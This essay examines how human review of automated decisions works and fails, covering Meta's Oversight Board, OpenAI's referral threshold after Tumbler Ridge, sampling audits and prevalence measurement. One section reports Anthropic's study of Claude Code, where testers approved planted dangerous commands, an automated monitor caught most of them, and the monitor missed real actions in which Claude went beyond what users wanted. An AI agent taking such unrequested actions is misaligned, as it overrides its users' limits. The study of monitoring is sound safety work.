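Reviewers can agree on the wrong answer, so disagreement is not a reliable way to find hard cases. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) reviews Meta's removal of an Instagram post showing insulting Arabic words for men with "effeminate mannerisms". The account was a space for discussing queer life in Arabic culture, and an exception to the hate speech rules covered the post. Meta restored it only because an employee happened to notice the removal and request a higher level of review. The Board objected to this "element of chance" and pointed out that employees can report only the mistakes they see. This puts content in languages they don't read at a disadvantage.

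Content that breaks the rules can also stay up after several reviews. Three moderators reviewed a video of men in Nigeria who had been beaten for allegedly being gay. The video exposed the men's identities and broke four of Meta's rules, but it stayed up until the Oversight Board took the case.

Meta may also struggle to learn why its reviewers made a mistake. In the Taliban case, it could not explain to the Oversight Board why two reviewers had made the same one, because moderators have to classify the violation but do not have to record their reasons. A short note on the exceptions they considered would at least show whether they had missed the context or misunderstood the rule, although writing it would take time from other reviews.

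Users who appeal to the Oversight Board have little chance of getting a ruling. Its *Q4 2022 transparency report* counts 193,137 submissions and five published case decisions in three months, or about one decision for every 39,000 submissions. The ratio is rough because decisions often concern earlier submissions. The Board picks cases for their wider importance, so it cannot serve as a regular appeals court for everyone. Verfassungsblog's *Articulating Legitimacy through Policy Recommendations* (2022), a commentary on the cross-check opinion, accuses the Board of criticizing design choices that its own structure repeats.

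Prominent disputes can also get the Board's attention outside the normal process. In October 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) published a statement from its co-chairs about Meta's handling of elections in Brazil and elsewhere and of the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches, while critics complained of suppression. An unknown user who loses an account to a glitch is unlikely to get a public statement from the co-chairs.

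### What the Board's rulings changed

The Board hears so few cases that it matters mostly for what Meta changes afterwards. A ruling binds Meta on the post under review, and the company must consider applying it to identical posts in a similar context. Broader recommendations are not binding, but Meta must respond to them within 60 days.

Some rulings did change how Meta handles large numbers of posts. In 2022, the Board considered a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that a reviewer had wrongly added to one of Meta's matching lists, so that Meta's system automatically removed copies of it. After the ruling, Meta set up a team to manage these lists and introduced a way to detect surges of harmless matches. Removing one bad entry protects every later copy, including those posted by users who would never have appealed.

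Some Oversight Board decisions changed Meta's rules. Meta had treated the Iranian protest slogan "marg bar Khamenei" as a threat because it literally means "death to Khamenei". The Board said that protesters were using it to mean "down with Khamenei", and Meta began to allow it in that context. Instagram posts with the slogan then rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts. Meta had also been removing many posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", near the name of a person it considered dangerous. After Meta adopted most of the Board's recommendations, the number of daily posts that used the word and received over 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. The Board presents both increases as results of its work. They are plausible evidence that more speech stayed up, but political events can also change how often people use a word, and neither comparison rules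 that out.

An Oversight Board ruling can improve the escalation process. After the Board criticized the removal of breast cancer awareness posts, Meta introduced a classifier for health content. Over 28 days in 2023, the classifier sent human reviewers about 1,000 posts that Meta would otherwise have removed without review.

The overall record is harder to judge. Meta had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026). The Board says Meta has implemented 75% of its recommendations, but Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, specifies in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that this means "in full or in part". The 75% figure also gives a clearer notice to users the same weight as a redesigned review process. Mansour adds that a few recommendations have been under assessment for more than two years.

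Repeated cases on the same subject suggest that change is often slow. Before the Pakistani case, the Board had asked Meta to explain how it handles figurative threats, and it had to ask again in that case. In March 2026, the Board made seven recommendations about deceptive AI-generated content. Meta declined to create a separate rule for such content, said it already followed one recommendation, partly accepted three and began assessing the other two. In September, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Board had ordered the removal of two more deepfakes and made nine further recommendations.

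Meta can also change its whole approach without asking the Board. In January 2025 it announced the end of its fact-checking program, which surprised the Board, according to The National (2025). The Board's remit has grown since then, so observers who considered it a lame duck at the time seem to have judged it too harshly. It has begun to review decisions to disable whole accounts, which can harm users far more than removing a post. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reported in June that one such ban had raised "serious questions" about due process. Another case, announced in the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) on 2 December, concerns an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name. The Board is legally independent,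 but it relies on Meta for information, no other platform has joined it, and its funding was secure only up to 2027, according to its five-year review.

### The ChatGPT account in Tumbler Ridge

AI companies also escalate cases from software to people. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems flag ChatGPT conversations and accounts, and trained reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. The reviewers can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

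In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged an account for possible misuse to further violence. Employees discussed whether to tell the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported about 25 injured.

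O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. A human reviewer had considered both a ban and a police referral, but OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. Unlike in the Arabic words case, the lower tiers had recognized the problem, and the case had reached people who could act.

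OpenAI has since made that threshold more flexible, because someone planning violence may not tell a chatbot the target, the means and the timing. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account if it were discovered today. She dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so it probably began before the attack. She did not mention rechecking earlier bans under the new criteria. A recheck might have brought this account up again in time to report it.

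The ban did not keep the user off ChatGPT either. She had a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning users missed. OpenAI found the account only after the police named her, and then shared it with them.

If OpenAI reported far more users to the police, many of them could be people who were not going to kill anyone. As an invented example, suppose it bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and one of them belongs to a future killer. If a looser threshold referred 500 accounts, including that one, the other 499 reports would be about people who weren't going to kill. Some of them might still need help, and others might have been writing fiction. O'Leary's letter doesn't include the real figures for how many accounts OpenAI bans for violence or how many more it would report under the new criteria. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the new threshold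 strikes a better balance than the old one, which missed this case.

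## Reviews in which the person does not really check

Triage and escalation achieve little if the person who receives a case approves the machine's decision without checking it. Such nominal reviews usually happen because the reviewer lacks something a real check requires, so even a conscientious person can end up doing them. Reviewers may lack time, since nobody can judge a ten-minute speech in 36 seconds. They may lack information, if they see an angry reply but not the post it answers, or competence, if they can't read the language. Some lack the authority to overrule the decision, as Meta's regional specialists did when a post needed an exception. Others have no reason to care, because they face no consequences for approving a mistake and fall behind if they look carefully.

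The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A company can't avoid this rule by having an employee sign off on whatever the software decides, because human involvement has to be meaningful. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) says meaningful involvement requires the power to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

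The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the test to Uber in April 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud, and it said employees had made the decisions. The court held that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic, so the drivers could rely on the rules for automated decisions. On this reading, a company needs evidence of what its reviewers did.

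### What approval rates hide

The approval rate is the easiest evidence to get, but on its own it is nearly useless for telling whether a reviewer really checks. If 1% of a system's decisions are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of the decisions, only slightly fewer than someone who approves everything. In a batch of 100 decisions, there is about a 37% chance that none are wrong, in which case both reviewers approve the whole batch.

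Planted test items are much better at separating careful reviewers from those who do not really check. These are cases with a known right answer that the operator mixes in with real ones to see whether reviewers catch them. In the invented example below, each reviewer handles 1,000 real decisions, 10 of them wrong, plus 20 planted errors. The careful reviewer catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 1% of correct decisions.

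| Reviewer | Real decisions approved | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 99% | 20 of 20 |
| Careful | 98.2% | 16 of 20 |
| Rejects one in 100 at random | 99% | Usually none |
| Approves everything | 100% | None |

A reviewer who rejects decisions at random can have the same approval rate as a perfect reviewer, so reviewers could meet a target for rejections without checking anything. An operator who tests reviewers by planting 20 wrong decisions should plant some correct ones too, because someone who rejected everything would catch all 20 errors. Twenty errors also give only a rough estimate of how well a reviewer detects them. A reviewer who catches 16 might have a long-run detection rate anywhere between about 58% and 92%.

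Planting test items is harder in moderation than the table suggests. They have to look like real items, and approving one must not put anything harmful online. They also need an undisputed answer, but even trained annotators agreed only moderately about which tweets were hateful. A platform would therefore mostly plant clear cases, and reviewers who do well on those may still do badly on the doubtful posts that triage sends them.

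Review times can expose a nominal review but can't rule one out. Someone who decides on a ten-minute video after 20 seconds hasn't watched it all, but taking ten minutes doesn't prove that they did. Time does affect quality, though. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

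An overturn rate, the share of decisions that reviewers reverse, is informative if the operator knows roughly how many decisions are wrong. In the earlier triage example, one queued decision in eight was wrong, so a reviewer who overturned only 1% of decisions would miss at least 92% of the errors. An overturn rate of one in eight would look better, but the reviewer might be reversing correct decisions and leaving errors in place.

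### Banned users at Meta and YouTube

Users see none of these measurements, so they judge whether a person checked their case by how quickly an answer arrives and how generic it sounds. In 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned their Instagram or Facebook accounts, often for alleged child sexual exploitation. According to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, more than 36,000 people signed a petition, and over 500 contacted the BBC. Many believed that AI was also deciding their appeals. Meta acknowledged that it had mistakenly banned some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem and did not comment on the claims about appeals. It often reversed bans after the BBC asked about them. One woman in Texas got her account back about seven hours after the BBC raised her case.

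A quick reversal suggests the mistake was easy to see once somebody looked, but it doesn't prove that nobody had looked before. Instagram banned a former teacher in London in May under its child exploitation rules. The BBC understands that a human moderator rechecked the case in June and confirmed the violation. Instagram restored the account and apologized at the end of July, but banned him again hours after the BBC asked about the case. If the BBC is right, the appeal did reach a person, who may have studied the account and misjudged it or simply confirmed what the software had found. Meta would need a record of what the moderator opened, and for how long, to tell which happened.

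The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first decision on a permanent ban, drew more than 750 public comments. Many commenters thought no person had been involved in their bans, even on appeal. People with grievances are more likely to comment, so the comments are weak evidence of how common the problem is. The Board upheld the ban, which was on an account that had threatened a journalist. It also said platforms should disclose the role of automation, let users explain their appeals in writing and prioritize human review in edge cases. A written explanation can give the reviewer information that the software never had. Meta welcomed the decision, according to MediaPost.

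The journalist's experience shows that a person can actually review a complaint and still miss the main problem. Meta employees she knew had to escalate her complaint twice. After the first escalation, reviewers removed a post that insulted her, but they identified two posts showing a bullseye over her face only after the second.

YouTube creators raised the same suspicion in the fall of 2025. Belanger (2025), in *YouTube denies AI was involved with odd removals of tech tutorials*, reported that YouTube had flagged long-standing educational videos as dangerous. Creators said their appeals failed faster than a person could have reviewed them. YouTube restored the videos but denied that automation was to blame. PPC Land reported that YouTube's support team told another creator on 8 November that "appeals are manually reviewed", and many others replied that their appeals had been rejected within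 minutes.

Five days later YouTube gave a fuller answer, which PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals* summarizes. YouTube said its staff had reviewed hundreds of complaints and the channels behind them again, upheld the vast majority of the terminations, overturned a handful and found no bugs. It also said it reviews only one appeal per termination and answers further ones with an automated email, which could explain some of the instant rejections.

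This answer is about whether the terminations were correct, but creators had asked whether anyone read their appeals. If nearly all the terminations were correct, an employee who rejected every appeal unread would also be right nearly every time. We therefore can't tell from the second review by YouTube's staff how careful the first one was. Some mistakes got through. PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight* describes the creator SplashPlate, whose channel YouTube restored on 10 December after wide publicity, saying it was "not in violation" of the rules.

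The result of a careful review can also fail to last. According to Search Engine Journal, the owner of a channel about electric cars told other creators that an automated system had cut off the channel's advertising income and that a human reviewer had then cleared the channel. Months later, YouTube terminated it for spam.

### Guessing from delays on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network with nearly 40 million users, lets outsiders see more of its moderation. Its default moderation service attaches public labels such as "porn" or "rude" to posts, and apps use these labels to hide posts or show warnings. For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues collected 10.7 million post labels from 2025. They measured how long after publication each post was labeled, and reasoned that software applies labels within seconds while people take hours or days.

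The median delay was 1.7 seconds for spam and 5.5 seconds for pornography, but 8.4 days for rudeness, 10.8 days for threats and 13 days for intolerance. Bluesky's own transparency report is largely consistent with this split. It lists the labels for rudeness, threats and intolerance as manual, and attributes 18% of nudity labels and 8% of self-harm labels to people.

No person could label millions of posts within seconds, so speed is good evidence of automation. A long delay is much weaker evidence that a person checked a post, because it includes the time before anyone reports the post and the time the post spends in the queue. The delay can be the same whether a moderator studies every conversation or clicks through a week-old backlog without reading it.

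Some slow labels may not reflect individual human decisions. Half of the takedown labels arrived between 7.3 and 9.7 hours after the post, which is a surprisingly narrow range for people reviewing varied cases. When Singh and colleagues removed duplicates from about 210,000 of these posts, only about 31,000 remained, so one decision or a scheduled job may have removed many copies at once. Labels for sexual drawings had a median delay of 10.8 days, although Bluesky's 2025 report says people applied none of them. Singh and colleagues explain this mismatch by citing Bluesky's report for the previous year, which says moderators mostly used the label when artists appealed against a stricter one.

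Singh and colleagues also rechecked 1,000 labeled posts themselves. They agreed that the post was harmful for 90% of the automated labels and 76% of the mostly manual ones, but for only 51% of the rudeness labels. Most of the posts labeled rude were replies, which the researchers judged without seeing the conversation. Bluesky's moderators may have had more information than the researchers, so the low agreement on rudeness does not necessarily mean the moderators were careless.

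### A planted command in Claude Code

Anthropic has published a direct test with planted items, though for a different kind of decision. Its Claude Code is an AI agent that carries out tasks through a series of actions, writing and running software on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before many of these actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, but when Claude presents plans for whole tasks, they reject 39% of the plans.

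The contrast suggests, but doesn't prove, that people read plans and approve permission requests without reading them. Most of the commands are probably harmless, and a user may reject a safe plan because they wanted something else. If 3% of the commands deserved rejection, users who approved 97% could have made no mistakes.

To test whether people check an AI agent's permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's monitor, an automated system that checks the agent's actions and blocks some of them, stopped 937 (89%)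 of the same commands.

Using the testers as a backup to the monitor would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The monitor missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those, about 5%.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who clicked fastest may also have reached 50 requests more often. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, and shorter shifts alone would not have prevented them, because even at the start about five testers in six approved the command.

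Anthropic ran the study on its own product, and published it while making the monitor the default. The testers also had no code, data or money of their own at stake, so developers protecting their own work might do better than 13.6%. The results are strong evidence that people can approve obvious dangers in large numbers, but weaker evidence of how often they do so at work.

Evidence from real use supports this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the monitor. However, an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. About a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks altogether.

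A careful person may still be better than the monitor. In Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the monitor missed 17% of 52 real actions where Claude went beyond what the user wanted. In these misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. Anthropic conceded that the monitor was arguably a step backward for someone who carefully checked every action, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

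### Why better systems get less attention

Careful checking also becomes less rewarding as the system improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* argues that organizations must then pay more for vigilance or quietly lose it. Some organizations may prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

Suppose a proper check takes a reviewer one minute, which they value at 50 cents, and the employer pays a bonus for each error they catch. If one decision in ten is wrong, a $5 bonus makes checking worthwhile. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the bonus has to be $500, and a reviewer who checked everything would earn it only about once every two working days.

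Planted items can help with this as well as with measurement. If one item in 50 is a planted error, and finding it earns the same bonus as finding a real one, a bonus of about $24 is enough. The employer pays roughly the same in total, but reviewers find something often enough to keep looking. Naito cites research showing that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so making errors more frequent may also make the real ones easier to spot.

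### When volume outgrows the reviewers

Capable and motivated reviewers can still fail if the work keeps growing faster than they can handle it. Naito made this argument in *The Supervision Paradox* (2026) and developed it in *Flow-by-Flow*, mainly for patent offices, courts and scientific journals. It rests on three premises:

- People or organizations remain accountable for errors, so they can't skip the review and blame the machine.
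- Review capacity is limited and grows slowly, because training people takes time.
- Anyone can submit material, and AI makes producing it cheap, so nothing keeps the volume within what reviewers can handle.

If volume then persistently exceeds capacity, Naito concludes, review becomes nominal. Proper review is possible only while

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of items per period, *L* is the time a proper review of one item takes, and *C* is the reviewer time available. With 1,000 items a day and six minutes for each, an office needs 100 hours of reviewing. If it has exactly 100 hours and submissions double, it can leave half of them unreviewed or give each one three minutes.

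Suppose daily submissions double from 1,000 to 2,000, and an organization chooses to allow three minutes for each review. If 1% of submissions contain an error and the detection rate drops from 80% to 40%, reviewers who caught 8 of 10 errors a day now catch 8 of 20. Managers who count only the errors caught see no change, although the number missed has risen from 2 to 12.

Hiring helps for a while, but Naito shows that a workload growing by a fixed percentage each year eventually overtakes a capacity that grows by a fixed amount. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity once delays this by about 2.6 years. Cutting the growth rate to 15% nearly doubles the time remaining, and if the workload stops growing, it never overtakes capacity.

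Naito therefore proposes limiting what enters review. Each verified person would get a fixed allowance of submissions, and the institution would cap its weekly reviewing hours. Anything beyond the cap would wait, so reviewers could give each item the time it needs. Large or complex submissions, and those beyond the allowance, would require extra time from the submitter. The system would measure size by countable features such as length, because judging content would require either more reviewers or another fallible machine.

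The arithmetic is sound, but too much work doesn't automatically make review nominal. An institution can openly leave some items unreviewed, as platforms do when they rank their queues and never reach the bottom. Review becomes nominal when managers require someone to sign off on everything anyway. Naito's estimates are also uncertain. In simulations with assumed inputs, the proposal delayed overload by a median of three years compared with only strengthening review, but most of that advantage disappeared if submitters learned to evade the rules within about six years.

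Platforms would find the remedy hard to adopt in full. They already cap how fast accounts can post, but a cap low enough for people to review every post would end social media in its current form. Platforms can more easily limit what enters the review queue, as with Lykouris and Weng's rule, which sets a higher threshold for admitting posts as the queue grows. But this relies on a classifier to judge content, which Naito wants to avoid because automated judgments also need checking.

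Naito is right that better accuracy alone may not be enough. If the volume triples while the error rate halves, the number of errors rises by half. But the Claude Code results weaken the case against automated checking. The monitor missed 11% of the dangerous commands, while the people missed 86%. People do need to verify such a monitor, but they can estimate how often it is wrong from a random sample of its decisions that is small enough to check properly.

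## Estimating the error rate from a random sample

A sampling audit estimates the error rate of all a system's decisions by having people carefully re-review a random sample of them. The margin of error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total number of decisions, so a random sample of a thousand gives about as precise an estimate for a billion decisions as for a million.

### The audit step by step

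Suppose a platform wants to know how many of its automated removals are wrong. It starts by defining the population, the exact set of decisions the estimate will describe. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, treats each policy area, market, language, model version and time period separately, because a result for one doesn't carry over to another. In this example, the population is a million removals that one classifier made in a month.

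The platform then draws 1,000 of these removals at random, giving each the same chance of selection. Appeals can't replace this sample, because users choose which decisions to appeal. The review queue can't either, because triage fills it with doubtful cases.

Experienced reviewers decide each case again without seeing the first decision or the classifier's score, since people tend to agree with an answer they already know. The platform removed every post in this sample, so it also has to mix in some posts that stayed up, or the reviewers could guess the first decision. They need the same evidence and rules that applied at the time, or a later rule change could make a correct decision look like a mistake. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label the same sampled removal, with a third settling any disagreement. This catches slips, but if reviewers disagree about what a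 rule means, there may be no clear right answer to compare the decision with.

Say the reviewers find 30 wrongful removals, or 3%. Another random thousand would probably give a slightly different number. The usual 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share of errors in the sample and *n* is the sample size. Here 0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000 is 0.0000291, its square root is about 0.0054, and multiplying by 1.96 gives about 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points. The error rate is therefore between about 1.9% and 4.1%, which means roughly 19,000 to 41,000 wrongful removals in the million. If the platform repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the margin takes four times as many reviews.

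The last step is to correct the system. Restoring the 30 posts would leave about 29,970 of the estimated 30,000 mistakes, so the platform has to find out what the errors have in common. If 12 of the 30 were news reports about the same terrorist group, the full million probably contains 5,000 to 19,000 mistaken removals of this kind. Engineers could then retrain the classifier on news reports or send such reports to human reviewers.

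A second audit can check whether the fix worked, but it may need a larger sample. If the true error rate fell from 3% to 2%, two samples of 1,000 would often fail to show it. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the platform would need about 3,800 cases in each sample.

### Rare errors and small groups

The formula works poorly when a sample contains very few errors. With 2 errors in 200 cases, it gives a range from −0.4% to 2.4%, even though an error rate can't be negative. Agarwal and colleagues warn that such simple intervals contain the true rate less often than they should when precision is near 99% and the sample is moderately sized. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 0.3% to 3.6% for the same sample.

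If reviewers find no errors, the formula gives zero plus or minus zero, which is far too optimistic. Suppose they check 3,000 decisions and all are correct. If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so an error rate of nearly 1 in 1,000 is still plausible. On a platform that makes 10 million decisions a day, that would be nearly 10,000 errors a day. As a rule of thumb, after a sample of *n* cases with no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 3/*n*.

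The table shows how quickly the required sample grows as errors become rarer. The first three figures in the last column are rounded from Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, and the fourth follows from the same formula.

| True error rate | Expected errors in a sample of 1,000 | Sample for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error | Sample to estimate the rate to within a fifth of its value |
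|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 29 | 865 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 299 | 9,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 2,995 | 96,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 300,000 | 9.6 million |

An error that occurs once in 100,000 decisions would happen 100 times a day on the same platform. If each of those errors left up a credible threat to kill someone, the platform would urgently need to know about them. But a random sample of 300,000 cases would turn up three examples on average, and reviewing it at two minutes a case would take 10,000 hours, about five people's work for a year. Planted test items can check for a rare error with less work, but only if somebody has thought of that error.

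Violations that a platform missed are usually this hard to find. For a system with the earlier example's 96% precision and 52% recall, a sample of 1,000 removals would be enough to estimate precision to within about 1.2 points. Estimating the number of misses to within a fifth would take a random sample of about 200,000 posts that stayed up, and that would only narrow recall to between 47% and 58%.

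Small groups cause a similar problem. If a platform divides a sample of 1,000 cases equally among 50 languages, each language gets 20. With a true error rate of 3%, the chance that those 20 cases contain no errors is 54%. With a rate of 10%, it is still 12%. If the platform draws the sample from all languages together, a small language may not appear in it at all. Getting the original margin of 1.1 points for every language would take 50,000 reviews.

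This matters in the EU because the DSA requires the largest platforms to report accuracy separately for each official language, as Agarwal and colleagues note. Outsiders can't check these figures against the public database of decisions because, as *Trading nuance for scale* points out, it doesn't record the language of the post. Meta samples removals in multiple languages and is confident that the result represents its platforms globally. That may well be true, but a Maltese speaker learns almost nothing about moderation in Maltese from a global result.

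Checking many groups also produces false alarms. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if each check has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40% in 20 independent checks and 92% in 100. If a platform compares 50 languages and investigates the one with the highest estimated error rate, that estimate may therefore be high only because of which items were sampled. The platform should check a fresh sample in that language before rebuilding anything.

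### Sampling more where errors are likely

Auditors can estimate the error rate more precisely with the same number of reviews by concentrating them where errors are likely. In stratified sampling, they divide the population into groups, called strata, sample each one separately and weight the results by group size.

Suppose a million posts stayed up, and 2,500 of them break the rules. A classifier gives high scores to 10,000 posts, of which 2,000 are violations, and low scores to the other 990,000, which contain the remaining 500. If auditors draw 10,000 posts at random from the whole million, they can estimate the number of violations to within about 980. If they instead draw 2,000 from the high-scoring group and 8,000 from the low-scoring group, the margin of error falls to about 520.

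About 4% of the posts in the stratified sample will be violations, because the auditors sampled heavily where violations are common. They therefore have to weight the results to get the overall rate. They multiply the 20% found in the first group by its 1% share of all posts, multiply the 0.05% found in the second group by its 99% share, and add the results. That gives 0.25%, the true figure. A bad classifier would make the estimate less certain but wouldn't bias it, because people still label every sampled post.

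Wei and colleagues tested stratified sampling on comments from six Reddit communities, looking for personal attacks. They used a language model to sort the comments into eight strata and a small number of human labels to estimate how much each stratum varied. This reduced the number of comments people would have to label by 15% to 42% compared with simple random sampling. The researchers estimated that moderators removed at most about 10% of personal attacks in r/politics and 84% in r/legaladvice. These are upper limits because the researchers couldn't fully see what moderators had removed and assumed every removed comment was a personal attack.

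Pinterest, where users save and share images, uses a continuous version of the same idea. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates the share of each day's views that went to rule-breaking posts. Posts with more views and higher risk scores are more likely to enter the sample. The estimate then corrects for this:

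prevalence = sum of (*C* × *Y* / *p*) ÷ sum of (*C* / *p*)

Both sums run over the sampled posts. *C* is a post's views that day, *Y* is 1 if it breaks the rules and 0 if not, and *p* is its chance of being selected on each draw. If two posts have equal views but one is ten times as likely to be drawn, each appearance of the likelier post counts one-tenth as much.

Over a year of daily runs, Pinterest's samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted only by views, with the same labeling budget. Estimates for very rare violations still had wide margins of error, so Dobi and colleagues take larger samples or combine a week of data in those cases.

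Neither method is good at finding violations that the classifier scores as very likely harmless. In the stratified example, the 8,000 low-scoring posts would contain only about four violations, each representing about 124 posts in the population. Posts containing drug dealers' new code word would fall into this group if the classifier scored them close to zero. Pinterest has the same problem, since a few sampled posts with large weights can noticeably shift a day's estimate. Auditors still need to devote many of their reviews to content that looks safe.

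### Measuring what platforms missed

Large platforms mainly apply these methods to views. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) explained that prevalence depends on how often people see a post, not on how long it stays up. A hateful post with a million views in ten minutes therefore counts far more than one with ten views in half an hour.

Facebook also published a "proactive rate", the percentage of the hate speech it acted on that it had found before users reported it. This was over 97% by 2021, but Facebook (2021) conceded that the figure didn't show what the company was missing. A platform that found 97 hateful posts itself, removed three more after user reports and missed another 900 would have a proactive rate of 97%. A random sample of views can reveal those missed posts because it includes content that neither classifiers nor users flagged.

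Facebook estimated how often people saw hate speech by sampling content they had viewed and sending it to reviewers in different languages and regions, since the meaning of an insult depends on culture. The first estimate, reported in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (Kantor, 2020), was about 0.10% of views.

According to Meta's latest figures, the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook fell by about 0.03 percentage points between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the drop to its use of large language models to close gaps in enforcement. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by about 0.05 points on both Facebook and Instagram, which Meta attributes to real-world events.

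YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, the estimated share of video views that go to videos breaking its rules. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and combines their decisions. The estimate leaves out spam. When YouTube (2021) first published the rate, it was 0.16–0.18%, more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017. If that range is a 95% interval, a simple random sample would need about 650,000 views to produce it, so even Google has good reason to use a more efficient design. According to Analysis Group's *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021), the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett called the method "thoroughly sensible" in a review that Google commissioned and paid for.

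A platform could lower either measure by removing more of everything, including harmless posts. Prevalence is therefore much more useful alongside precision, which Meta began publishing globally in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Precision was then above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it had risen to around 92% on Instagram, compared with 91% on Facebook. Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains that the company estimates the number of wrongful removals by multiplying out such percentages. At 91% precision, 90,000 of every million removals are wrongful, three times the rate in the example above.

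### When the measurement itself changes

Reported prevalence can change because the people or software doing the labeling have changed. The reported prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose in the second quarter of 2025, but Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed the rise to better measurement and said actual views had not increased. In the third quarter, the reported prevalence of nudity and violent content rose on both Facebook and Instagram, and that of bullying rose on Facebook, largely because Meta had changed reviewers' training and workflows. The apparent rise in nudity on Instagram in the fourth quarter had the same cause.

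Some of the fall in nudity on Facebook in 2026 could come from a change in how Meta measures prevalence, though better enforcement may explain all of it. In March, Meta announced that it was starting to use AI tools to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The fall appeared in the next report. Meta could settle the question by labeling one sample with both the old and new methods and publishing the two results.

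A change in the rules can also change the measured rate. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, which slightly raised the violative view rate. The rate rose because videos that had been acceptable now counted as violations.

Pinterest uses a large language model to produce most of its labels, at about 5% of the cost of human review. Specialists check the model's instructions and test it on cases with known answers, and people re-label a random part of each day's sample. On test cases labeled by specialists, the model's accuracy was within about 3% of human reviewers'.

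However, even a very accurate labeler can distort the measurement of something rare. Imagine a million views, of which 1,000 are of rule-breaking content. A model recognizes 90% of those and wrongly flags only one harmless view in 1,000. It will report about 900 real violations and 999 false ones, so measured prevalence is 0.19% when the truth is 0.10%. A standard correction is

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

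where *f* is the share of harmless items the model wrongly flags and *r* is the share of violations it recognizes. Here that gives (0.0019 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.10%.

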